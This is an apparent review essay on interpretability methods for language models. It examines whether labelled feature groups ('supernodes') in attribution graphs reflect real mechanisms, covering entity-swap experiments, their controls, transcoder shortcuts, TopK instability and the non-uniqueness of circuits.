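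The advantage of these rules over human or language-model judgement is that anyone can check why a feature is in a group. The rules are also fairly stable. Moving a main threshold by 10% changes the role of at most 1.5% of features. But four roles are a coarse division, since clustering algorithms run on the signatures of about 8,000 features selected between 8 and 13 clusters.

The 2025 version also compared these groups with clusters based on cosine similarity, using the Michael Jordan prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, members of the probe-prompting groups scored 0.43 for peaking on the same token, compared with 0.18 for the cosine clusters. This is rather weak evidence of similar meaning, because the method uses those same peaks to form the groups. The method doesn't use the graph's edges, so it doesn't ensure that the members of a group affect the same later features.

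### Swapping one entity for another

To test whether the groups act on the output, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer a question about one entity as if it were about another. They used four kinds of question:

- **U.S. states:** the capital of the state containing a given city, for all 50 states.
- **Books:** the author of the book featuring a given character, for 10 characters.
- **Products:** the founder of the company that makes a given product, for 12 products.
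- **Paintings:** the first name of the painter of a given work, for 10 paintings.

To swap Texas for California, the researchers give the model the prompt about Dallas, multiply the contributions of the Texas-related groups by −2, and multiply those of the groups from the California graph by 20. A swap succeeds if the target answer appears in the text the model then generates. Some partial matches count, such as "Mark" for Mark Zuckerberg, so the success rates may be slightly inflated, but the same rule applies to the controls.

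One control is a group drawn at random from the features outside all the named supernodes, with the same number of features in each layer as the group under test. The other is a group built by adding features in order of influence until their total influence equals that of the tested groups.

| Questions | Probe-prompting groups | Matched random groups | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
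| U.S. states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The last column covers fewer pairs for paintings, and apparently for products too, since the stated number of product pairs is 132 but the percentages and counts fit only 90. On the pairs in that column, the probe-prompting groups succeeded 50.0% of the time for products and 16.1% for paintings.

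The figure of 0.7% for U.S. states also looks too low. Another table in the paper gives a success rate of 4.6% for single random groups at the standard strength, and the best of several attempts can't do worse than their average. This hardly affects the conclusion, because even if the three random groups for each pair had always succeeded on different pairs, their combined rate at that strength would be 13.8%, still far below 72.8%.

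Random groups show that changing many features in the right layers is not enough, but they may have much less influence than the tested groups. The other control has the same total influence as the tested groups but uses far fewer features. Neither control is matched for the size of the change to the activation vectors, so a control matched for number, influence and size would be a stricter test.

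### How much the search over settings adds

The success rates in the table come from a search. Each question has three kinds of group: one for what the prompt names (the city), one for the middle step (the state) and one for the answer (the capital). For every pair, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of these groups and different strengths, then kept the best result. The next table shows the contribution of each choice separately.

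| Questions | All three groups, standard strength | Best combination for the whole set | Best combination for each pair | Strength also adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. states | 31.4% | 43.6% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Books | 6.7% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

For U.S. states, choosing a combination separately for each pair gives a result 26 percentage points higher than using the best single combination. Someone predicting the result of a new swap wouldn't know which combination to choose, so 43.6% is a better estimate of how well the groups work than 72.8%. The random groups had fewer chances to succeed, with three groups tried at two strengths, compared with seven combinations at two strengths. The control based on influence had only one set of features, although the researchers adjusted its strength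 too.

The labelled groups still do better without any search. With all three kinds of group at the standard strength, they succeeded on 31.4% of the U.S. pairs, compared with 4.6% for single random groups. Birardi and Paulo also measured the largest lead that the target answer had over its rivals in the first ten tokens:

$$\text{margin} = \max_{t \le 10}\Big(\ell_{B}(t) - \max_{e \ne B}\ell_{e}(t)\Big)$$

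Here $\ell_B(t)$ is the logit of the target answer's first token at position $t$, and $\ell_e(t)$ is that of another answer from the same set of questions. For U.S. states, the average margin was +2.86 with the labelled groups and −2.31 with random ones. For books, it was +6.70 and −0.73. The labelled groups therefore raised the correct author above the others even at a setting where the model rarely produced the name.

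The standard strength of 20 was often too high. When the search found a strength that worked, it was usually around 2.4 or 6.9. In the swap from Ohio to Oklahoma, for example, a strength of 20 made the model begin with a fragment of computer code, while a strength of 5 worked. Higher strengths of 50, 100 and 200, tried on 80 pairs that had nearly worked, produced no new successes.

### Removing an answer is easy

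The random groups rarely produced a chosen answer, but they usually removed the original one. At the standard strength, swaps with random groups removed the original answer 74–88% of the time, depending on the type of question. Swaps with labelled groups removed it 38–93% of the time, less often than the random groups did for books, products and paintings.

When the intervention is this strong, the loss of the original answer is therefore hardly evidence for a group. These swaps combine a negative factor with a large boost to other features, so the result may not carry over to an experiment that only reverses a small supernode. Still, it is a good reason to include a random control whenever the main result is that an answer became less likely.

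Producing a specific new answer is a better test, because the features have to carry the right information. By this test, the results for paintings are weak. Compared with a control that used the most influential features, the labelled groups alone succeeded on 8 pairs and the control alone on 3, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). First names such as Claude and Leonardo refer to many things besides painters, and the groups for a painter and his first name overlap. Birardi and Paulo also found the highest rate of error nodes in these graphs, at 17%. One successful swap replaced *La Grande Jatte* with *Water Lilies*, but "Claude" was already the model's third-ranked token beforehand.

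### Automatic and human groups for Dallas

People had already grouped the features in a public graph of the Dallas prompt, so Birardi and Paulo could compare their automatic groups with human ones. They tried to make the model answer "Austin" on the prompts for the other 49 states. The human annotation has 22 features in five groups, and the automatic one has 458 features in eight.

The automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 states and the human groups for 38, a difference too small to favour either method. But the human groups boosted an average of only 4 features per attempt, compared with 96.5 for the automatic groups, and typically worked at about half the strength. Most of the features in the automatic groups may therefore add little to the swap.

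The comparison tests how well the human groups introduce Texas, but not how well they suppress the original state. In every condition, the researchers suppressed that state using features from the automatic method, about 1,253 on average.

Choosing features by influence alone worked much less well. The 100 most influential features in the Dallas graph succeeded for six states, and the top 200 for one. Part of this gap comes from the number of attempts, because the labelled groups were tried in seven combinations for each state and the influential features in one. Individual attempts succeeded 30.1% of the time with automatic groups, 26.2% with human groups and 12.2% with the top 100 features.

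In an earlier version of this control, the researchers used the automatic labels to select among the most influential features, and the control succeeded for 63–82% of the states. They dropped this version because it no longer tested influence alone. About 90% of the 21 most influential features belonged to named supernodes, so the top-ranked features did include suitable ones. The labels seem to help mainly by showing which of those features to leave out.

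The researchers shuffled the names of the human groups so that the same seven combinations picked the wrong features, and none of the 49 swaps worked. The shuffled selections had less than a third of the influence of the correct ones, which may partly explain the difference.

A few features are not always enough. In swaps towards Facebook, the researchers boosted the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features of a 67-feature set, at strengths from 20 to 200, but only the full set produced the right founder. A few well-chosen features can work, as in the Dallas result, but the Facebook swaps show that influence is a poor way to choose them.

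Completeness and replacement scores would not show which grouping is better. In the 2025 version, the automatic subgraph for the Dallas prompt scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.57 for replacement, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the full graph. Both scores count every excluded node as an error, so an annotation with 458 features would score higher than one with 22. The scores also depend very little on how the features are grouped. Three groupings of the same 39 features for the Michael Jordan prompt had nearly identical scores.

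### Do the groups survive a rewording?

A group that reflects a real step should still appear when the question is worded differently. Birardi and Paulo describe a test with five wordings for each entity. They report that individual features behave consistently across prompts, with stability scores above 0.90 and the same peak token 85–98% of the time.

The figures for the overlap between whole sets of features are harder to interpret. The table is labeled as a comparison of wordings and gives an average Jaccard overlap of 0.47 for U.S. states, 0.36 for products, 0.31 for books and 0.29 for paintings. But the U.S. figure is an average over 1,225 pairs, which is the number of pairs among 50 states (50 × 49 / 2), and the pair counts for the other questions fit the same pattern. The table therefore seems to compare different entities, such as Texas and California, rather than different wordings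 of one question.

The Dallas and Oakland graphs also support this reading. They share 148 features, and another 117 appear in only one of them, for an overlap of 0.56. Birardi and Paulo call this pair unusually similar and say the average for U.S. states is about 10–15 points lower, which roughly matches the 0.47 in the table.

The figures are still useful as a comparison of entities. For U.S. states, overlap falls from 0.54 in early layers to 0.29 in late ones, as we would expect if the late features are more specific to one answer. Of the features shared by two U.S. graphs, 77% are in a supernode with the same name in both. Another 16% move to the matching group for the new entity, for example from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento", and 7% end up in groups with no sensible relation. For books, 40% end up in such unrelated groups, which Birardi and Paulo attribute to trouble matching literary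 names.

Little is therefore known about how stable whole groups are when the prompt is reworded. A feature can respond consistently while the group around it changes, because different wording can bring other features into the graph.

### Control of the answer and the path to it

A successful swap shows that researchers can use a group to control the answer, but the control may bypass the step named in the diagram. For example, if the boosted features include a "say Sacramento" group, they can raise the logit of "Sacramento" directly, without the model having to work out California's capital.

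Swaps that change only the middle groups give the experiment's best evidence for a path through the middle step. For U.S. states, changing only the state groups succeeded 24.1% of the time, slightly more than the 19.8% for changing only the capital groups. For books, changing only the book groups succeeded 63.3% of the time, compared with 10.0% for changing only the author groups. The natural explanation is that the model finds the author from the book, and that intervening on features for the book works better than intervening on features for the name. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* supports the same kind of step by doubling and zeroing state and country groups of per-layer transcoder features.

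Intervening on the features for what the prompt names as well usually lowers the success rate. Adding the character groups to the book and author groups reduced it from 66.7% to 5.6%, and adding the city groups to the state and capital groups reduced it from 43.6% to 31.5%. Birardi and Paulo think this is because these features represent the model's input rather than the output it should produce. The drop could also occur because boosting even more features by a factor of 20 disrupts the model more.

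The middle groups had low success rates for the other two types of question, 9.1% for products and 1.1% for paintings. One failure shows that a convincing name doesn't establish what a group represents. The researchers used the company groups to swap Windows for Oculus, whose founder is Palmer Luckey. "Palmer" never became likely, but "Rift", the name of the headset, reached a probability of about 55%. The intervention had a strong and specific effect, but the features called "company" seem to have represented the product.

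Even the book result doesn't confirm the edges in the graph. Birardi and Paulo judge success by the model's output, and the book groups might contain features that promote the author's name directly. To test the path, they would also have to record the groups between the book and the answer and check that features for saying the new author's name become active only after the book features change.

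## When a coherent group is not the model's own mechanism

A supernode can have a clear name and control the model's answer but still misrepresent how the model produces it. Its features may reproduce the model's activations through different steps than the model uses, or the graph may omit the cause that matters. Even without these problems, other groups of features might pass the same tests.

### Skipping the middle step

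Suppose a model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature that responds to A can write to both layers, so it can produce B and C directly. The reconstruction is just as good, but the graph has an edge from A to C, even though the model computes C from B.

The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut. It depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one, which grows from 1 to √2, or about 1.41, when a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers instead of just one. With an activation of 1 and $c = 1$, this raises the tanh penalty only from 0.76 to 0.89. A separate feature that reads B and writes C would add another 0.76, so skipping the middle step adds about a sixth as much penalty as keeping it.

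A tiny network with weights set by hand shows that training can find such a shortcut. The network has two MLP layers and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) for inputs of 1 or −1, where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

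$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e$ is 1. When both pairs differ, the four neurons add up to 2 and $i$ is 1. Otherwise $i$ is 0.

The researchers who built this network trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly with no active features in the second layer. Four of its features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the result straight to the second layer's output, so the CLT replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can only write to their own layer, also reconstructed the network perfectly but did learn the second step.

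Readers questioned how much this matters. One pointed out that a single MLP layer could compute the whole function. The researchers replied that this network uses two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to show how the network solved the task. Another cared about a wrong mechanism only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for an example with inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers liked the idea but thought faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods.

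On the input 1, −1, 1, −1, setting $e$ to zero lowers the sum of the four neurons from 2 to 1, so $i$ drops from 1 to 0. The CLT wrongly predicts that $i$ will stay at 1, because a first-layer feature writes it directly. Researchers test supernodes with this kind of experiment, so the shortcut matters even to someone who only cares about predictions.

The same fault is harder to show in a language model because nobody knows the true steps, so the evidence so far is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while per-layer transcoders had a similar number in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the positive contributions to the top answer came from CLT features in layers 0 and 1. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally.

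The per-layer and CLT graphs for one prompt suggest different mechanisms for the same answer. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B correctly predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, one supernode promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs in general. Steering the verb features with a factor of −0.7 changed the answer to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The CLT graph has no general verb supernode. Its "sell" features connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model memorised the text.

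A reader objected that this CLT might just have missed one feature. The researchers answered that they would expect the penalty to cause missing middle features. They also admitted that the CLT could be right about this prompt and the per-layer graph wrong. The steering results make that less likely, since the verb features affect the output on more than one text, but this is still a single case. The researchers' preferred fix is to penalise each layer's decoder directions separately. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen3 saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

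This bias removes middle steps but doesn't invent them, so it gives no reason to doubt the Texas step that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT. However, the direct route from "Dallas" to "say Austin" may be smaller than it appears, because part of it could be a Texas step missing from the dictionary.

Per-layer transcoders can also take shortcuts, but within a layer. A survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), describes a proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, which trains a transcoder's output to respond to small changes in its input as the MLP's output does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures this agreement for six Gemma Scope transcoders. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1–0.2 lower in cosine similarity than the MLP's own neurons. Most of their agreement came from features that closely resemble single neurons.

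### A circuit that researchers already knew

Researchers can also check a dictionary by applying it to a mechanism they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2 small with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should be completed with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

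Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and built a graph for this prompt. It selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers, then tried about 100 different starting years and measured how much each feature promoted every possible ending.

The CLT did find relevant features. The one with the strongest edge to "18" is in layer 8 and fires just before later years in historical text, even when one of the dates is in Roman numerals. But its effect on the output hardly depends on the starting year. It promotes endings above 12, especially those above 60, so it would promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Other features cover very narrow ranges. One is active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and mostly promotes endings from 10 to 30. Another is active only for 11.

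On the 1711 prompt, an annotator could reasonably group the features for larger endings into a supernode called "later year". A reader would infer from the name that each member compares two numbers, but the layer 8 feature favors much the same endings whatever the starting year. If the starting year were 1790, the group's narrow features would also drop out, and others would have to replace them. The group as a whole might still perform the comparison, because many narrow features can add up to a general rule.

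Some influential features don't fit the known mechanism. One favours small numbers. Another promotes even endings after odd starting years, but fires most strongly in phrases such as "pros and cons", just before the second half of a contrast. Goodfire suggests that selecting features over many prompts might remove some of these distracting features and give a cleaner circuit. However, the researchers didn't change any features in the model to test their effects, so the extra features could be real parts of the computation that the earlier study missed. The experiment is stronger evidence that CLTs find relevant features than that those features divide the computation in the same way as the neurons.

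### Interventions that change which features are active

An attribution graph includes only features that are active on the original prompt. If an intervention switches other features on, the graph can't predict their activity. Li measured how often this happens with SAEs of the residual stream. Most of these SAEs use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each token position.

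In a constructed example, TopK keeps two of three features. An intervention in an earlier layer lowers feature Q's score by 0.2 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | TopK activation | ReLU activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| Q | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 → 0 | 3.0 → 2.8 |
| R | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 → 2.9 | 2.9 → 2.9 |

With TopK, a small change in one score turns Q off and R on. The graph predicts that Q will have an activation of 2.8 and R will stay at zero, so it misses nearly all of the change. With ReLU, both features stay active and Q changes only slightly. A ReLU feature can also turn on or off, but only when its score crosses zero, so its activation changes gradually instead of jumping.

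The example is typical of real TopK dictionaries. On five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero switched features in the next layer on or off in 74–89% of cases. When this happened, these features accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in activations. On a public ReLU pair, setting one feature to zero switched features on or off in 69% of cases, but they accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

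Li's solution is the margin graph, which adds the predicted change to the score of every feature, active or not, and then selects the top features again. For one Pythia-70M pair, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1. The usual graph was already fairly accurate for the ReLU pair, with an error of 0.075.

Selecting again helps less when an experiment changes many features at once, as supernode experiments do. When Li ablated all 16 active features of the Pythia-70M pair together, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly higher than the usual graph's 0.631. Stronger steering also changes the selection more often. Multiplying a single feature by 0.9 changed the selection in 19–25% of cases, and multiplying the feature by 4 changed it in 95–99%.

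The margin graph predicted activations more accurately than the usual graph, but its activations gave a worse prediction of the model's output. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into the model on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. The average error in the logit difference between the two verb forms was 0.285 with the margin graph, 0.146 with the usual graph, and 0.237 for a prediction of no change.

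The reason is that a TopK dictionary exaggerates small changes. When R replaces Q, the decoder removes one direction with a strength of 3.0 and adds another with a strength of 2.9, even though the model's activation vector has hardly moved. The features that switched on or off produced a change that was, at the median, 1.25–1.72 times as large as the change in the model. The part the SAE fails to reconstruct shifts to cancel the excess, but Li's test held that part fixed.

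A feature that switches off after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost a step. If Q and R both stood for Texas, a supernode containing only Q would seem to vanish, while one containing both would barely change, which is a reason to group closely related features together. It isn't clear how much of this applies to the CLTs in most supernode studies, which use JumpReLU. Their features do jump when they cross a threshold, but one feature switching on doesn't force another off, and Li didn't test such a pair.

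### Attention patterns and the multiple-choice question

The graph can also omit the most important cause. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The model answered B. The graph shows features for the letter B in the question leading to features that promote "B" in the answer, but it doesn't show why the model chose B over the other options.

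The missing step is in the attention patterns. Attention heads moved information from option B because the model had recognised it as correct, but the method treats those patterns as fixed. A supernode named "B" on this graph would pass a simple test, since suppressing it should make the answer less likely, but it would not explain how the model identified the correct date.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graph to cover this. Before normalisation, the score that determines how much position $q$ attends to position $k$ is a product of the two activation vectors, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features:

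$$\mathbf{x}_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\;\mathbf{d}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the two positions, $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for each head. The researchers also calculate how much of every edge each head carries. With transcoders, this quickly becomes impractical because an edge can cross many attention layers. In a model with 8 heads per layer, a signal that crosses four layers can take 9⁴ = 6,561 routes, because at each layer it can pass through one of the heads or none. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAE features of the residual stream at every layer, so an edge crosses only one attention layer, but effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear.

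For the multiple-choice question, the researchers found a small set of attention heads that tend to attend to "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. They tested this by weakening these features on option B and adding them to A or C, and the results supported their account. But they couldn't find out how the model computed "correct answer", because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

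Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features at the word "banana", including general noun features, lead to the features that decide the answer. The small differences between the "banana" features in the two graphs don't explain the opposite answers. The main difference is in the attention heads. One set carries the signal when the colour fits the fruit, and another when it doesn't. In the yellow prompt, increasing a feature for red and suppressing one for yellow, only where these heads read the colour, changed the answer to "No". A supernode diagram with boxes for "banana" and the colour would leave out the comparison between them.

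Other fixes change the units or the model. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention layers with many small sparse units called Lorsa. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* uses these units as the attention features in its graphs for Qwen3 1.7B. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that it uses fewer attention connections. Explaining 90% of the attention effects behind an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads. A graph made this way describes the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

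### Errors, suppressed features and the choice of output

Even with recent dictionaries, error nodes carry much of the influence on the output. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) introduces a transcoder that shares a fixed number of active features among all layers. Its replacement score averaged 0.62 over 100 prompts, and two alternatives scored 0.58, so about two fifths of the influence passes through error nodes. Completeness scores were around 0.9, so features can explain most of the immediate inputs to a group near the output without tracing a complete path back to the prompt.

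Suppressed features are harder to notice, because they don't even appear as errors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people switch off the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features therefore have no nodes in the graph for a question about Michael Jordan, and the graph omits one reason why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by pairing such questions with ones about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and focusing on features active on at least one question in each pair. They also suggest searching for features that would become active after a single ablation. Li's margins could help, because they show which inactive features are closest to the cutoff.

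A graph also includes only features that affect the output it is traced from. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built CLT graphs on the same prompts for both the next token and the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next token. Ablating features found only in the next-token graph always changed the token but left the average score at 101.8.

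Part of this contrast follows from how the features were selected, because a feature that strongly affected both targets would have appeared in both graphs. The contrast was also weaker for truthfulness, where ablating features found only in the probe's graph changed the token in 25% of cases. Still, the toxicity result shows that two features can carry information about the same concept while only one affects what the model writes. A supernode called "toxic" could contain either kind of feature, or both, depending on the target the annotator chose.

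### A different dictionary, different groups

A second dictionary often doesn't contain the same features as the first, which makes it harder to accept a group of those features as part of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across seeds. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than ReLU dictionaries, even with the same number of active features. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

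Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each SAE feature was to reappear in a new training run. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Each unstable feature mattered little on its own, and many responded to rare details of spelling or wording. Unstable features also tended to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces from run to run, even though their directions changed.

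A group of features could therefore be more reproducible than its members. Suppose one dictionary has two Texas features whose directions are at right angles, and a second dictionary has two in the same plane but rotated by 45 degrees. No feature in one dictionary has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any feature in the other, so a strict matching rule would match none of them, even though either pair can describe every vector in the plane.

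Li's comparison of attribution graphs across seeds is consistent with this. Matching each SAE feature with at most one feature from another seed recovered 22% of a graph's squared edge weight, while describing each feature as a combination of several others recovered 57%. For the part of the graph that connects active features, combinations recovered 85%, but this fell to 47% when Li allowed only the other dictionary's active features. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Restoring the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth.

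The two dictionaries therefore contain much of the same information, but a supernode can include only active features. If one seed's dictionary has three active Texas features and the other's has two, with a third just below the cutoff, their "Texas" groups will seem to differ more than the underlying graphs do. Li's figures are for TopK SAEs of the residual stream in Pythia-70M. CLT features with JumpReLU may be more or less stable.

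### Clear labels from untrained models

Clear labels are not good evidence for a group on their own, because SAEs can also produce them for models that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs for the trained models, both on reconstruction and on how well automatic descriptions predicted where features fire.

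Even a random model gives each token its own vector, so a dictionary may find a feature that fires on the word "Texas". The feature's label would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the model had learned to compute. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random models and better measures of how abstract a feature is. Detection scores for supernodes also depend on how well descriptions predict activity, so a supernode could score well without reflecting anything the model had learned.

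*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a similar check for the dictionary, comparing ordinary SAEs with ones whose decoder directions are random and stay fixed throughout training. If the SAEs with fixed directions score nearly as well on a measure, a good score on that measure can't show that training found the model's own features. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent check for supernodes. One could build attribution graphs with a fixed random dictionary, ask a language model to group and name the nodes, and count the convincing names.

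Tests that make the model give a specific new answer are much less vulnerable to this problem. A model with random weights hasn't learned that Sacramento is the capital of California, so no feature for the word "California" could make it answer "Sacramento" through a capital-finding step.

### When several groups fit

Even if the dictionary is accurate and the graph is complete, several groups may explain the answer equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows this in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

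Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found much the same in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their main task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". After finding one circuit of attention heads and MLP layers, the researchers searched for another while penalising any connection that the first had used. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chooses the right name every time when the rest of the model is set to zero. They share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those used by either, though about 46 would be shared by chance.

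Across 20 runs of the search, the circuits used 7,382 different connections, and only 11 appeared in every circuit. The researchers also found a circuit of three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced the model's accuracy to about 31%.

These results are less damaging than they look, because the task is easy to satisfy. A circuit only has to rank one name above another, and a search that penalises overlap may find connections that do this but aren't the ones the model normally relies on. A stricter test leaves fewer alternatives. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%, compared with 6% under the easier requirement. Chen and colleagues say that the circuits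 are meaningful and affect the output, but that none should be called *the* mechanism.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks the same question about small groups of MLP neurons. For each group of 12 neurons, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets. One experiment used questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the middle step is "Simba" and the answer is "Scar". Yavuz took the group's activations from the simpler question of who the main character is and copied them into the full question. This made the middle step more likely than the correct answer for 28 of 32 questions in three small models, while copying the activations of random neurons never did.

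Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer in each of these 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened mostly when the model was unsure, in 13 of the 15 questions where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits but only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs another test. It is plausible, though, because many different interventions could change the answer when the lead is small.

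A second experiment shows that comparison with random neurons can be too weak a test. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3 0.6B for questions about capitals with two possible answers. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The effect also appeared on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions changed nothing, because those values were nearly the same on every question. The model's answers depended on the neurons being active, but the neurons carried no detectable information about any particular country.

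Replacing a "Texas" supernode's activations with values from a question about another state would rule out this possibility, whereas zeroing the supernode and comparing it with a matched random group would not. Lindsey and colleagues' swaps with California and Georgia features come close to this test, which is another reason to give them more weight than a simple ablation. But replacement can also do general damage. In the Lion King experiment, substituting activations from an unrelated question also removed most of the correct answer's lead, so it matters whether the intervention produces the expected new answer.

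Groups can also change with the wording of the prompt. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes research that treats a circuit as a statistical estimate, with some variance, made from a sample of prompts. In that research, paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits markedly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that the variation depends on the size of the units. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers stayed similar across examples, but they were also similar for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied a lot between examples.

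Two groups with different features can still belong to the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes structurally distinct circuits that implement the same computation. Similarly, two annotators might draw "Texas" supernodes that share few features, but both groups might receive input from "Dallas" and help the model answer "Austin". Their diagrams would then show the same step and differ only in which features they assign to it. To distinguish this from a real disagreement, researchers would have to replace each group's activations with values for another state and check whether both swaps produce that state's capital and affect the same later features.
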